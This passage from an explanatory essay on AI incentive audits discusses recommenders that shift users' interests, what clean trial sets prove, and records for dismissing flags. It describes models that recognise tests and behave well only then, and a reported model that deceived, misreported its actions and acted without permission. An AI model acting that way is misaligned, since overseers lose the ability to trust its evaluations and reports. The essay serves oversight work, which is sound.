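The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in similar articles and affected whether they kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift further and faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy. A test that finds no problem in a weak version of a product may therefore be weak evidence about a stronger version.

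Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most of the small tests, but it didn't work well in the simulated recommender. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list countermeasures for this kind of shift among the methods that remove control incentives. An auditor should want to see such a remedy work on the product itself before setting a flag aside because of it.

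The researchers built the opportunity for influence into these toy environments, but the results are still strong evidence against treating the third claim as a lasting property of a system. Changing the training method made the claim false, even though the environment and each learner's own reward stayed the same.

### What a clean set of trials proves

Suppose an auditor watches 3,000 independent trials and never sees the harmful behaviour. If its true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

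p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 events per million decisions, and a popular recommender makes far more than a million decisions. If the true rate were 100 events per million, 3,000 trials would still produce no events 74% of the time. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million trials with no events. How low the rate must be depends on how much harm each event does.

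The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the system always treats rewordings alike, the auditor has only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The trials also have to resemble real use, because a clean result in one setting is poor evidence about another. Zaman and colleagues measured manipulation by six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios. When they ranked the models in five settings, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

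Small changes to a setting can also matter. Fable 5 nearly always paid to discover the danger when Malenfant scripted the other agent's behaviour. In the full game, where the other agent was also a live model, it chose to discover the danger 55.6% of the time when the fee was zero and only 5.6% when the fee was 0.15.

The problem is harder if the system can recognise tests and behaves differently during them. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in normal use, and the bound rises to about 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound, and the auditor usually doesn't know how many it recognises. Tests built from recorded real requests are harder to recognise. Monitoring the system in real use avoids the problem if the system can't tell when it is being watched, but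 this detects harm only after it has begun.

Behavioural tests are more convincing when they find a problem. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

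OpenAI didn't need to identify the incentive behind this behaviour to decide against a release. A few hundred bad episodes can establish that a model does something, so behavioural evidence alone can justify stopping a release. But it is a weak basis for dismissing a flag without other evidence, because even thousands of good episodes can't rule out the behaviour.

A company that decides not to release a model may still use it internally. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* notes that many of the publicly known security incidents with AI agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. An auditor who sets a flag aside should specify where the system will run.

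### Keeping a record that can reopen the question

Developers of safety-critical software already have rules for dismissing warnings. MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, suppliers and engineering consultancies, sets them for projects that use its coding guidelines (MISRA, 2020). When a tool reports a possible violation and the developers conclude there isn't one, they have to record why the code complies. If they think the tool is wrong, they should try to get its maker to agree. In either case, a suitably qualified technical authority has to approve the record.

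The rules are stricter if developers want to keep code that really does break a guideline. The record must give the reason for the violation, the circumstances in which it is acceptable and any precautions, and must let reviewers find every place it occurs. MISRA doesn't allow developers to break a guideline just for convenience, or when a reasonable alternative exists. Some guidelines are mandatory, and developers can't break them even if they document the violation. An auditor could likewise decide before testing that some flags, perhaps on the system's ability to alter its own reward, always require a redesign.

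In MISRA's example of such a record, a software team leader requests an exception for a multiplication that would otherwise run up to 100 times slower, and the engineering director approves it. The exception applies only when the code multiplies exactly two 16-bit numbers, so it no longer covers the code if a programmer later adds a third. An incentive audit needs records like this, in which the conditions that justified a decision also show when someone has to review it.

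Ordinary software projects have looser rules for dismissing warnings. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined samples of the warnings that developers had switched off in open-source Java projects. Only 5% of the warnings switched off in configuration files and 4% of those switched off in the code itself were false positives. Another 27% and 34%, respectively, were real problems that developers had left unfixed. Most of the rest described the code correctly but required no change. A dismissal is therefore very weak evidence that a warning was false.

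Dismissals also go out of date. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends telling developers about suppressions that no longer do anything useful and about the risk of accidentally hiding other warnings. Software can do some of this checking. *RFR* (Joelsson, 2025) quotes a proposal by Archie Cobbs for the Java compiler to warn programmers about any suppression that doesn't suppress a warning.

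A record for an incentive flag should state which of the three claims the auditor is making, and for which version of the system and its diagram. It should name the person responsible for keeping the claim true, name a different person who approved it, and list the changes that would reopen the question. Where possible, software should detect those changes, because the engineer who edits a click model may never have read the audit.

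### The recommender's flag

For the recommender, the evidence the auditor should require depends on the share of real clicks in the reward:

| Share of real clicks | Claim | Evidence required | Reopen the flag if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, enforced in code | absent | trace of everything that feeds the reward; failed attempts to train with real clicks | the reward code or the click model's inputs change |
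| At most 5%, enforced in code | too weak | calculation over all the ranges together | the limit rises, the click model's lead for calm posts falls below 0.02, or a new measurement falls outside its range |
| 30% | not acted on | paired training runs; trials on realistic requests; monitoring in use | the company retrains the recommender or changes how it trains it |

At 0%, the auditor can set the flag aside as false. There should still be a separate check for the influence of earlier posts in the click model's training data. The owner should probably be the engineer in charge of the reward code, since only a change to that code or to the click model can bring the incentive back.

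At 5%, the flag is correct, and the record should describe the incentive as present but too weak to make polarising posts best. The company can automate most of the reopening conditions. Each time it retrains the click model, a script can compare the predictions for calm and polarising posts and stop the release if calm posts lead by less than 0.02. The company would also have to repeat its measurements of users from time to time, since no script can detect that people have become easier to provoke.

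When the share of real clicks is 30%, polarising posts earn 0.024 more reward than calm ones. Further training on the same reward therefore pushes the recommender towards polarising posts, even if the trained version shows only calm posts in 3,000 trials. The auditor could accept one fixed version for a limited time, with monitoring, if the company had a strong reason to keep the design. Otherwise, the auditor should keep the flag until the company lowers the share of real clicks.
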